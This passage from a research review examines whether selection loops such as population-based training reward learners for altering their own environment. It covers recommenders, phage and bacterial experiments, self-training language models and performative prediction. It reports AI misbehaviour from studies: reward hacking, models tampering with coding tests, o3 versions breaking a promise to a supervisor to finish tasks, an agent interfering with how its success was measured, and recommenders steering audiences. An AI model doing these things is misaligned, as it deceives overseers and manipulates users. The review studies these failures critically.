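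The formulas also predict that in the cooperative state, after conversion to the 2020 rewards, both Q-values should be about −0.05 and the learner should cooperate on about 89% of steps. In the experiment, the Q-values were −0.07 and the learner cooperated on 80% to 90% of steps. This close agreement suggests that the 10 cooperative runs weren't a fluke of one program, and that cooperation might last as long as the learner keeps exploring at the same rate.

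Banchio and Mantegazza also show that the effect disappears if the learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance by working out what the action it didn't take would have earned. This supports the correlation explanation, because such a learner can compare both actions in the same state. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the analysis with simulations in which the two players explore at different rates.

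Q-learners that can see the previous round may learn to cooperate in another way. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two of them can learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. They can do so even if they start by always defecting, whereas the learner in the 2020 test needed a favorable start. The proof assumes self-play, in which a learner plays against a copy of itself. In simulations without self-play, the players still cooperate most of the time, although they keep changing strategies.

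This work supports the claim that correlation alone can lead a learner to act on an incentive it was supposed to ignore. None of it involves an outer loop, so it doesn't test whether PBT has the same effect.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site to test whether the effect of PBT would appear in something closer to a real product. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article.

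1. A user arrives. Types with greater loyalty to the site are more likely to visit.
2. The recommender, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, predicts which type of article the user will click, and puts one at the top of the page.
3. The user clicks an article according to the interests of that type.
4. The type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article increases slightly, at a rate of 0.003.

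The changes in loyalty and interests correspond to the two forms of ADS described earlier, and they happen with or without PBT. If a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, one visit makes that type about 1.5% more common relative to the others, and 100 such visits make it about 4.5 times as common. Frequent visitors become more loyal and visit even more often. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type.

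The experiment used 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site and the same initial audience. In the PBT condition, the outer loop ranked them by accuracy every ten steps and copied weights from the best to the worst, without changing any settings. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

With PBT, accuracy improved faster and reached a higher level. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Krueger and colleagues ran the trials long enough that the audience usually narrowed to one type of user, and they concluded that the increase in shift under PBT wasn't temporary.

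A recommender that predicts better also shows users more of what they like, which makes them loyal sooner, so the faster change isn't enough to show that PBT selected recommenders for changing their audience. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. PBT was associated with larger changes in both the audience and its interests when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can act on the incentive that PBT reveals.

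This comparison helps, but recommenders with equal accuracy can differ in skill, because an audience of one type is easier to predict than an audience of ten types. A recommender can reach 70% by predicting well for a mixed audience or less well for a narrow one. The 60% threshold may also partly reflect timing, since accuracy rises during a run. Many of the low values probably come from early steps, when PBT had made few copies and the audiences had little time to change.

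The recommender experiment is also less convincing than the unit tests because nobody measured whether the recommenders gave up any current accuracy. In the unit tests, altering the environment lowers the current score, so a learner that keeps doing it must benefit from the later state. PBT may have favored recommenders because they changed their audience, or it may have copied good predictors that did so as a side effect. Testing every recommender on a fresh copy of the original audience would help separate these possibilities, because a recommender that owed its score to an easier audience would lose that advantage.

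Krueger and colleagues varied the rates of change and found similar results as long as the initial audience was fairly evenly mixed and its composition changed faster than its interests. They suspect that rapid changes in interests weaken the effect because the recommender has to relearn what each type will click, whereas a change in the mix of users leaves its existing predictions valid. If so, PBT should favor changing the audience mainly on sites where readers come and go faster than their tastes change.

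## Evolving populations in the laboratory and in simulation

Krueger and colleagues decided in advance how their learners could change their environments. Bacteria and viruses evolve their own ways of doing this, and biologists can follow them in the laboratory for hundreds of generations. They can also control how far the organisms spread and how often they start again in a fresh environment. Both should affect whether an organism's descendants benefit from the changes it made to its environment.

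### Viruses that spare their hosts

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It enters a cell, multiplies inside it, and bursts it to release new phages. The uninfected bacteria nearby are part of the phage's environment, and it uses them up as it spreads.

In an experiment published in 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the phage T4 in a large network of small cultures. They moved samples either only to nearby cultures (local migration) or to any culture in the network (unrestricted migration).

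Unrestricted migration favored "rapacious" phages, which enter and leave cells quickly, while local migration favored slower, "prudent" ones. Rapacious phages displace prudent ones when both share a culture, but they also wipe out the bacteria sooner and produce fewer phages in total.

The pattern of migration matters because it affects how often prudent and rapacious phages share a culture. Suppose, for simplicity, that a culture with only prudent phages produces 200 new phages, one with only rapacious phages produces 100, and a mixed culture produces 110 rapacious phages and 10 prudent ones. If every culture is mixed, rapacious phages outnumber prudent ones by 11 to 1. If no culture is mixed and each type starts with half of them, prudent phages outnumber rapacious ones by 2 to 1. When the unmixed cultures are split equally between the two types, prudent phages are the majority as long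 as fewer than a third of all cultures are mixed. Local migration keeps that share low, because neighboring cultures tend to contain phages of the same descent.

The result agrees with Lehmann's condition, since under local migration the bacteria that a prudent phage leaves alive go mostly to its own descendants. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, calls the opposite case "self-shading". A parasite that spreads fast soon leaves most infected hosts with only infected neighbors, so if it can't travel far, it runs out of hosts to infect.

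Kerr's group later found a genetic basis for the difference. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) report in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* that mutations in a single gene, rI, make T4 more virulent and are enough to explain why the better competitors are less productive. These mutations were more common under unrestricted migration, as expected if selection was responsible.

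The phages therefore still changed their environment when mixing increased. More mixing removed the advantage of leaving hosts for later, but phages still benefited from using them up first.

However, besides affecting which phages inherit the surviving bacteria, migration returns bacteria to cultures where they have died out and brings together phages with different mutations. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) shows how much this mixing of phages can matter. In closed compost communities, one phage showed no detectable evolution over 40 weeks, despite massive outbreaks. When phages could migrate between communities, existing variants recombined, many new mutations accumulated, and the new variants replaced the old ones. The study didn't test restraint, but it gives a reason not to attribute every effect of migration to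 relatedness.

### Fast and slow killers

In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) varied relatedness and the supply of hosts separately. They used strains of another phage that kill the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in either about 29 or about 37 minutes. The fast strains compete better inside a cell infected by several phages but spread less well to new cells.

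Each of 24 phage populations occupied 12 wells, and each well started with 100 million phages and only 100 bacteria. In half of the populations, each well received a single strain, so its phages were close relatives. In the other half, each well received one fast and one slow strain. Leggett and colleagues made bacteria scarcer in some populations by waiting 24 hours between transfers instead of 8. At each transfer, they mixed the contents of the 12 wells and started new wells with phages picked at random from the mixture.

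After three transfers, or about 20 phage generations, the populations took the following times to kill.

| Time between transfers | One strain per well | Two strains per well |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (more bacteria available) | about 31 minutes | faster |
| 24 hours (fewer bacteria available) | about 28 minutes | about 28 minutes |

Relatedness made a difference only when bacteria were more plentiful. Over 24 hours, the fast strains multiplied more than the slow ones even when each grew alone, so slow killing created no benefit for relatives to share. This is consistent with Lehmann's model, in which restraint has to produce a surplus before it matters who inherits it. It also shows that keeping relatives together isn't enough to produce slow killing. Leggett and colleagues argue that fast killing can itself be prudent, because it also reduces transmission.

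The 8-hour result shows that relatives don't need to stay together for long. Every transfer mixed the whole population, but slow killers still did better when they had a well to themselves, because killing slowly benefited them before the mixing.

Leggett and colleagues selected among strains that an earlier experiment had produced, and they caution that this limited the possible outcomes. In a longer experiment, the phages might have had time to evolve a different form of restraint.

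### Bacteria whose environment is reset

Resetting an environment should make altering it less worthwhile, because later generations don't inherit the changes. In *Rapid evolution of adaptive niche construction in experimental microbial populations*, Callahan, Fukami and Fisher (2014) let several populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* adapt to a new laboratory environment while frequently resetting its conditions and severely reducing its spatial structure. Bacteria that altered their environment to their own competitive advantage still appeared within about 100 generations, and the trait was ubiquitous by about 400.

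The evolved bacteria did badly in an environment that their ancestors had modified, and this unexpectedly contributed more to the fitness effect than any gain from their own modifications. They had become highly dependent on the specific changes they made. Similarly, the harmful allele in the two-locus model is better than its rival only after the environment has changed. Comparing the bacteria only in the altered environment would misrepresent how much they had improved.

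Houpt, Hernandez and Turner (2026), in *Mutations in filamentous bacteriophages spark eco-evolutionary feedbacks in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found an even clearer case. They grew 16 bacterial populations for 1,000 generations, eight at high density and eight at lower density, and moved them to fresh medium every day. Houpt and colleagues expected the dense populations to change their medium more, and so to adapt more often to their own changes. To test this, they filtered the cells out of old cultures and grew bacteria in the remaining liquid mixed with fresh medium.

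In 13 of the 16 populations, the evolved bacteria coped better with this liquid than their ancestor did. Density made little difference, since the 13 included seven of the dense populations and six of the others. But in unmodified medium, the evolved bacteria grew worse on average than the ancestor, even though they had been transferred to fresh medium every day.

The cause was a virus that the bacteria already carried. The ancestor's DNA contains two normally harmless viruses, called phages, and mutations made one or the other multiply rapidly. The mutant phages inhibited the ancestral bacteria, so selection favored bacteria with changes to the hair-like structures that the phages attach to. These changes made the bacteria resistant but less mobile. Houpt and colleagues also removed phages from some of the liquids and added them to others, to separate the phages' effect from that of other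 substances the bacteria had released.

The daily transfers couldn't eliminate this change. A 100-fold dilution leaves 1% of the old liquid, and phages in that 1% can multiply again. The bacteria also carry the phages' genes into the fresh medium. A reset is much less effective against a change that can reproduce than against one that only persists, such as acidity.

It is less clear that selection favored the bacteria for altering their environment. The mutant phages may have spread simply because they copied themselves faster, and the bacteria may then have adapted to the changed environment. *Spatial structure* (2026), a review of microbial ecology and evolution, notes that many biologists reserve the term niche construction for traits that evolved to modify the environment to the organism's benefit. By that definition, Callahan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of niche construction,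 while Houpt and colleagues mainly show adaptation to an environment the population had changed.

### Benefits that arrive before the reset

Bacteria can divide many times between resets. In Houpt and colleagues' experiment, the dense populations went through 6.6 generations a day and the others 11.2. Suppose a strain that alters its surroundings produces 2% fewer cells per generation than its rivals for the first three generations and 10% more after that. If the reset comes after three generations, the strain is 6% behind. If it comes after 6.6, the strain is about a third ahead and starts the next round with a larger share of the population, even though the reset has destroyed the altered environment that gave it the lead.

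Resetting can therefore fail without contradicting the dispersal condition, which doesn't limit the benefits an individual receives during its own life. Similarly, when a culture is reset only after several generations, a lineage can benefit from its changes before the next reset. Frequent resets should protect against changes that are slow to bring benefits, but not against those that bring them quickly.

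This explanation is incomplete because rivals in the same culture can also use the altered medium. The strain that alters it gains on them only if the benefit stays near its own cells or if it is better suited to the altered medium than they are. The dependence that Callahan and colleagues found fits the second possibility. Bacteria usually pass on the genes for altering the medium together with the genes for growing well in it, much as PBT copies all of a learner's parameters. But a single mutant among 100 million cells would barely change the medium, so this better explains how such a strain could keep its lead than how it first became common.

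Removing an altered environment can also slow adaptation without preventing it. Red flour beetles release secretions into their flour that help protect them against disease. In *Experimental Removal of Niche Construction Alters the Pace and Mechanisms of Resistance Evolution* (2025), researchers exposed beetles to a bacterium that kills insects. In each generation, some beetles lived in flour with normal amounts of secretions and others in flour with much less. With normal amounts, resistance evolved in as little as three generations, but all the exposed groups became resistant within six. Gene activity differed strongly between the groups, so they seem to have become resistant in different ways. The experiment provides no evidence about whether selection favors releasing the secretions.

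### Competition within and between niches

In simulations, researchers can control the form of competition as well as the environment. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier varied both for agents that can improve or degrade the places where they reproduce. A place's quality determines how many agents it can support. Part of that quality is natural and fixed. The rest is what agents have added or removed, and half of it decays each generation. Agents also inherit a preferred quality, a tolerance for other qualities, and a mutation rate.

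With one place, or niche, the population died out in all ten runs. With 20 niches it died out in four runs, with 50 in three, and with 100 in two. In a single niche, all the agents' changes accumulated faster than the agents could adapt. Improving the niche was no safer than degrading it, since each preceded five of the ten extinctions. With many niches, agents could leave one they had altered and let the changes decay.

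These runs used global competition, in which all agents compete to reproduce based on their average fitness across the niches where they can survive. With 100 niches, this usually produced an arms race. The population crowded into a few similar niches, and by chance its combined changes pushed their quality up or down. The agents then had to adapt in the same direction, which let them move into the next niche and change that too. In nine of ten runs, they ended up at one end of the row of niches, four times at the high-quality end and five times at the low-quality end. Populations that couldn't alter their environment stayed near the middle. In another run, agents degraded their niches until they had to leave, returned once the damage had decayed, and repeated the cycle until they died out.

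Under local competition, agents compete for places in each niche based on how well they do there. Agents in the same niche altered it by similar amounts, with about a hundredth of the variation seen under global competition. They improved some niches and degraded others, so the niches became more different from one another. To cope with the changes, populations evolved a broader tolerance under global competition and a higher mutation rate under local competition.

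Population-based training resembles global competition when it ranks learners from separate environments against each other, and local competition when the learners share an environment. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's results suggest that local competition doesn't stop learners from altering their environment if doing so puts them at no disadvantage. But their simulations didn't include alterations that disadvantage the learner making them, so they can't show whether selection would favor those. They also didn't vary dispersal directly. Offspring inherit roughly their parent's preferences, so they may often end up in similar niches.

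### Simulations that never reset

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, let agents evolve for a million steps on a grid of 200 by 400 cells without resetting it. A small neural network controls each agent, and no outer loop scores the agents. An agent that keeps its energy high enough for 140 steps produces a slightly mutated copy of itself on its own cell. Agents die if their energy stays too low for too long, and none live longer than 650 steps. Food grows back mainly next to existing food, so agents that clear an area leave little for those that live there later.

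At first, food was plentiful and most agents kept moving. When food became scarcer, a second type spread, which stayed near a patch of food and waited for it to grow. Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents on their own in smaller environments. Nine ate less readily where food was plentiful than where it was scarce. When agents could reproduce during a test, so that competitors appeared, they ate more.

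Offspring born next to uneaten food inherit it, so this restraint could be an example of what Lehmann's model predicts, as Hamon and colleagues suggest but leave to future work. The population collapsed in three of five runs, and their main analysis covers one of the two that survived. Restraint may look more common than it is if populations without it tend to die out before anyone can study them.

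Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, simulated a similar world of up to 2,500 agents, in which an agent could give some of its energy to a neighbor. They made life harder for infants in several ways, such as letting them extract less energy from food, and ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps for each setting. The more being fed extended infants' lives, the more agents evolved to feed others and to favor their own offspring. The size of that benefit explained about a quarter of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale).

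Taylor-Davies and colleagues then removed agents' ability to recognize their own offspring in one set of runs, and in another placed offspring at random on the grid instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding evolved, but random placement weakened it considerably more. This agrees with the dispersal condition, although feeding an infant doesn't alter the environment. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness, because agents can feed only those next to them. Random placement therefore also removed most opportunities for parents to feed their offspring, even when they could recognize them.

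Reinforcement learning usually runs in episodes, and the environment returns to its starting state after each one. Hamon and colleagues argue that this rules out niche construction, because later generations never encounter the changes that earlier ones made. They didn't test this argument by running the same simulation with resets.

The argument applies to changes that would have to last from one episode to the next, but the bacterial experiments suggest that it doesn't apply to changes that help an agent within the same episode. For example, an agent that spends the first tenth of an episode making the rest easier can still earn a higher score.

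## Experiments with language models that influence their own training

A language model can write the problems it trains on, choose how hard they are, or edit the code that controls how it works. Its outputs then help determine what it or its successor learns next, much as the recommender's choice of articles determines who its later readers are. But a model can influence its own training without having been selected for doing so.

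1. Does an outer loop compare several learners and keep the better ones? If there is only one learner, whatever it does to its environment comes from its ordinary training.
2. Does the altered environment last until a later comparison and affect the score? A model that changes only its training tasks can't make a fixed test easier.
3. Does the benefit go mainly to the learner that made the change, or to its copies? If all learners benefit equally, none of them gains on the others.

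If the answer to any of these questions is no, selection for altering the environment can't explain a higher score. The model may instead have become more skilled, or it may be reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way its designers didn't intend.

### Training on whatever frees up storage

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) built networks of simulated computers and told a small language model to find and free storage space on them. In principle, the model could use that space to store copies of itself or its training data.

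1. The model writes code to explore the system, lists strategies for gaining space, and writes code to carry one out. If its code fails, it sees the error message and gets three attempts to fix it.
2. The system runs the code and measures the change in available storage.
3. If the run gained space, all of its prompts and responses become training data, with equal credit for each.
4. After about 4,500 such records, the researchers fine-tune the original model on them, and the new version takes over.

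Dodgson and colleagues produced 13 versions in each of three lineages. Up to version 5, every lineage trained on all its earlier data. After that, the Terese lineage continued this way, while Miri trained on only its three latest datasets and Katalin on its three most successful ones. The table gives the average share of storage that each lineage freed in separate test runs that were not used for training.

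| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

The models got better at the task. The last Terese version also freed 15.7% of the space on Windows systems, which it had never trained on, compared with 3.6% for the original model. It is harder to tell which way of choosing data works best, because each method had only one lineage and Terese was already far ahead at version 5, when all three lineages still chose their data in the same way.

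In the Terese lineage, the share of code that ran successfully rose from 21% to 85%. First-attempt success rose from 11% to 55% by version 3 but was zero from version 6 onward, the result that most surprised Dodgson and colleagues. They believe the models learned to fail on purpose because the error messages were informative. They argue that when a model's outputs shape its later training, selection favors behavior that maximizes "post-update fitness", or success after the next round of training.

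The evidence for this is weak. An informative error message helps the model later in the same run, before any update, and the run enters the training data because it gained space. Equal credit also removes any pressure to write working code at the first attempt, since the failed attempt counts as much as the fix. The pattern isn't stable either. Terese's version 11 never succeeded at the first attempt while collecting training data, but did so about 35% of the time in separate test runs. A better test would compare these models with one that is never retrained and one that trains on data from elsewhere. Dodgson and colleagues mention both controls but don't report results for either.

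The experiment also involves no selection among learners. The three lineages never competed, and each new version replaced the previous one even if it was worse, as happened repeatedly in the Katalin lineage. The loop does select among runs, and the data from the selected runs return to the lineage that produced them. Changes to the simulated computers last only until the agents have filled or broken the system, when the researchers supply a new one. Until then, the changes make the task harder, because later runs cannot gain space that an earlier run has already taken. Since even a lineage that wrecks its system gets a new one, "survival" overstates what the loop rewards.

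### Redesigning the next training tasks

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model direct control over its training environment. The model solves puzzles in which several agents must cross a grid to their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of reinforcement learning, it reads a breakdown of its failures, then sets the mix of map sizes, the density of holes and the frequency of conflicts between agents for the next 4,000 puzzles.

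Chen and colleagues trained the model on puzzles with two agents and tested it on a fixed set with three, four or five. Its score on the fixed set rose, which wouldn't have happened if the model had only made its later tasks easier. The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which it found a valid solution.

| Training | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
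| One random mix of puzzles | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Untrained model chooses the mix | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Model in training chooses the mix | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

The redesign therefore raised skill, even though the model's cuts to the largest maps, first to 5% of its puzzles and then to 3%, might look like an attempt to avoid hard work. After training on its own mix, the model solved 32% of the largest three-agent maps, compared with 19% after training on the random mix. The untrained model was a worse designer, and at first it dropped the four largest map sizes.

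The size of the improvement is less certain. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions for the designer and kept the one that did best on these same tests, which probably overstates the improvement. When they added a full description of the training algorithm to the instructions, the model did worse on all three tests than it had with the random mix.

Chen and colleagues trained only one model, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving puzzles but never for designing them, so it had no incentive to make its tasks easier. The result could be different if an engineer trained several such models and kept the one that scored best on its own puzzles. The final model solved 69% of the smallest three-agent maps and 32% of the largest, so under that rule a model could gain 37 percentage points just by choosing the smallest maps instead of the largest.

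### Models that write and answer their own questions

In self-play training, a language model both writes and solves tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one model write short programs and predict their output. The model earned more reward for writing programs whose output was hard to predict. In one version, it answered each question 16 times, and each answer's reward was the share of answers that agreed with it. The tasks went into a pool used for later training. A filter could restrict the pool to programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

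With the filter, the model's accuracy on a fixed test rose from 14% to 67%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even though the solver soon earned almost the maximum reward. It had learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Rewarding correct answers instead didn't prevent the collapse, because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from one run to the next.

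Small leaks in the filter were hard to detect from test results. When the filter let through 5% of the faulty tasks, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy held up until the leak was much larger.

This is ordinary reward hacking. The pool of tasks persists and affects later training, but there is only one model, and it is rewarded immediately for agreeing with itself. The writer's incentive is also the opposite of the recommender's, since it gets more reward for making tasks harder. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system where the writer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The writer can make tasks artificially hard by making them flawed or unsolvable, so this system also filters out such tasks.

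These systems normally keep every update. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, examined 96 updates that Skill Self-Play made on valid tasks and found that 60 did not make correct answers more likely. They then added a rule that keeps an update only if the new model beats the current one on fresh questions. In three self-play systems, this cut the harmful share of accepted updates from 47–77% to 13–16%.

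The full method is closer to natural selection. In each round, it trains two branches from the current model, chooses the best of the three, and trains that one further on worked solutions from an archive. The result must then beat the current model on fresh questions. This selects among learners, but the branches share the benefits of the archive, since a losing branch's solutions stay there and can help the winner. Both models in the final comparison also answer the same questions, so making those questions easier wouldn't give either an advantage.

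*Break Step* (2026) has the reverse arrangement, with an inherited environment but no selection. In two of its experiments, three models write text into a shared pool, and the researchers train a fresh copy of each original model on the whole pool. Only the text passes from one generation to the next. Each model contributes a fixed share of the pool, however good its text is, so a model can't increase its own representation by changing the pool.

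An AI agent can also train other models without being retrained itself. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools for preparing data, training small models and evaluating them. In one set of runs, the agent made 111 attempts and kept 7 as improvements. This is selection among trained models on fixed benchmarks, but nobody retrains the agent, so its success doesn't make its own behavior more common.

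### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek a high score in general, instead of teaching it one particular way to raise that score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which a model can pick up as a narrow habit without learning what its grader rewards.

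One experiment measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents about the preferences of its automated grader and of some other party, such as the company's leadership. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then behaved as its own documents said the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the other party's.

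Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
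|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it more honest, but describing one that rewarded finishing hardly changed its behavior. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style when they averaged over 14 tests, though it was weaker in some tests than in others. All of this evidence comes from a single training run.

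They also studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to pass coding tests and that had learned to tamper with the tests. One shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

The two experiments are cases of reward-seeking and reward hacking. Neither compared several learners in order to copy the best, so neither selected for altering an environment that later learners inherit. Tampering with a test changes the environment that determines the score, but it is rewarded within the same task, so ordinary training can reinforce it directly.

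Reward-seeking could still make a model more likely to alter its environment deliberately. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their tasks let a model accept a lower score now in return for an easier task later.

### Archives of self-modified agents

Some systems do select among many agents and let each agent's descendants inherit the changes it made. The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Each agent consists of an existing language model, which never changes, and code that determines how the agent uses the model. The system starts with one agent and repeats four steps.

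1. It picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The improvement carried over to another benchmark that was not used for selection, where the best agent solved 28.9% of the tasks and the first agent solved 14.2%.

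The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first condition, since its agents compete for the chance to reproduce. But it doesn't meet the second, because the benchmark tasks stay the same whatever earlier agents do. Offspring inherit their parent's code, but that code is part of the agent, not its environment.

In a separate run with a different goal, one agent earned a perfect score by interfering with how its success was measured instead of solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of reward hacking. Any offspring would have inherited the change, so selection could have spread it, but one such agent doesn't show that this happened.

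Archives could still favor changes whose benefits come slowly. Unlike PBT, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents and gives all of them some chance of reproducing. Two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their parents. If agents could alter an environment that persisted, a change that lowered the score at first would be more likely to survive in an archive than under PBT.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues didn't let their agents change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. If agents could change these rules too, the outer loop would become part of the environment they can alter.

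The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). The measure helps identify agents whose descendants improve, even if the agents' own scores are unremarkable. But if agents could alter the tasks their descendants face, it might also reward them for making those tasks easier.

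## Choosing among deployed models: theory and field data

A company that runs a news feed or a chatbot also has an outer loop. It tries a new version on some users, compares the results with the current version's, and keeps whichever scores better. The environment here consists largely of people and the data they generate, which engineers can't reset between trials. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, helps to work out which versions these comparisons favor.

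### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model θ therefore produces its own data, D(θ), and a model can be good in two senses.

- A *stable* model is the best one for the data it produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
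- An *optimal* model has the lowest loss, or average error, once its own effect on the data counts too.

Economists studied a version of stability in the 1950s, when they asked whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Suppose turnout in an election is 20% plus half of the turnout that newspapers forecast. A forecast of 40% then comes true. But even if a model agrees with the data its deployment produces, another model may have a lower loss once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

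A small example shows how far apart the two can be. A model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome averages 0 whatever the model predicts, but its variance is 1 − θ, so higher predictions make it less variable. On the data that θ produces, a guess of c has an expected squared error of

(1 − θ) + c².

Retraining treats the data as fixed and adjusts only c, so it sets c to 0. The next model predicts 0, which makes both the variance and the loss 1. Further retraining changes nothing. If engineers instead deploy several models and compare the resulting losses, each model's θ affects both the variance and the prediction error, and its loss is 1 − θ + θ².

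| Prediction θ | Variance of the outcome | Error added by the guess | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The engineers will pick θ = 0.5, which is a worse guess but makes the data easier to predict. On the same data, a guess of 0 would have a loss of only 0.5, but the loss would soon rise, because deploying that guess returns the variance to 1.

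Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, learning, which means doing better on the current data, and steering, which means moving to data on which a lower loss is possible. In the example, switching from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss on the old data from 1 to 1.25, and the change in the data then lowers it to 0.75. The whole improvement comes from steering, as it did for the recommender whose boring recommendations drove away its difficult readers.

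Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on a visible feature of the coin and partly on the published forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining from a forecast of 50% for one kind of coin gives forecasts of 70%, 74% and 74.8%, then settles at 75%, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model forecasts 83% for the same coin, which then lands heads 77% of the time. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, and its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188).

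Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is how sharply the loss curves, and β is how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. They also show that under similar conditions the stable and optimal models lie close together. Without such conditions the two may be far apart, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

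### What retraining leaves alone

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models that influence their data much more strongly. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. Suppose the watch time equals the video's quality plus twice the prediction. If the first prediction is 0, the next three rounds of retraining give predictions of one, three and seven times the quality, and the predictions keep growing. Adding a large enough penalty on high predictions stops this. With a penalty of 4 in Hardt's equations, the predictions settle at a third of the quality. These predictions are far below the actual watch time, but they rank the videos by quality.

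Hardt's result requires that part of the outcome be independent of the model and that the average outcome respond to predictions in a fairly simple way. Under those conditions, retraining doesn't necessarily amplify the first model's predictions, even when feedback is strong.

The same equations allow deployment to change the mix of users in almost any way, as long as no kind of user disappears. A sufficiently flexible model still learns the same predictions, because the best prediction for each kind of user stays the same. Retraining therefore doesn't push a recommender toward an easier audience. But an operator who compares models by average accuracy favors one with an easier audience, even if no prediction improves.

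### How this relates to ADS

Performative prediction and ADS describe nearly the same phenomenon. Krueger has said that ADS is slightly more general because it also covers systems that don't make predictions. He added that performative prediction researchers were only slowly getting to the subject of his own work, the incentive to cause the shift.

The distinction between learning and steering is close to that question, but much of the field treats the optimal model as a goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, object to the earlier focus on stable models because a stable model's loss after deployment can be far from the lowest possible, and they develop algorithms that reduce this loss directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe other methods, which deploy slight variations of a model and move toward those that performed better. Such methods will find models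 that steer whenever steering lowers the loss. Designers at a bank or a traffic service may want that, but Krueger and colleagues would regard a recommender that improved its score this way as cheating.

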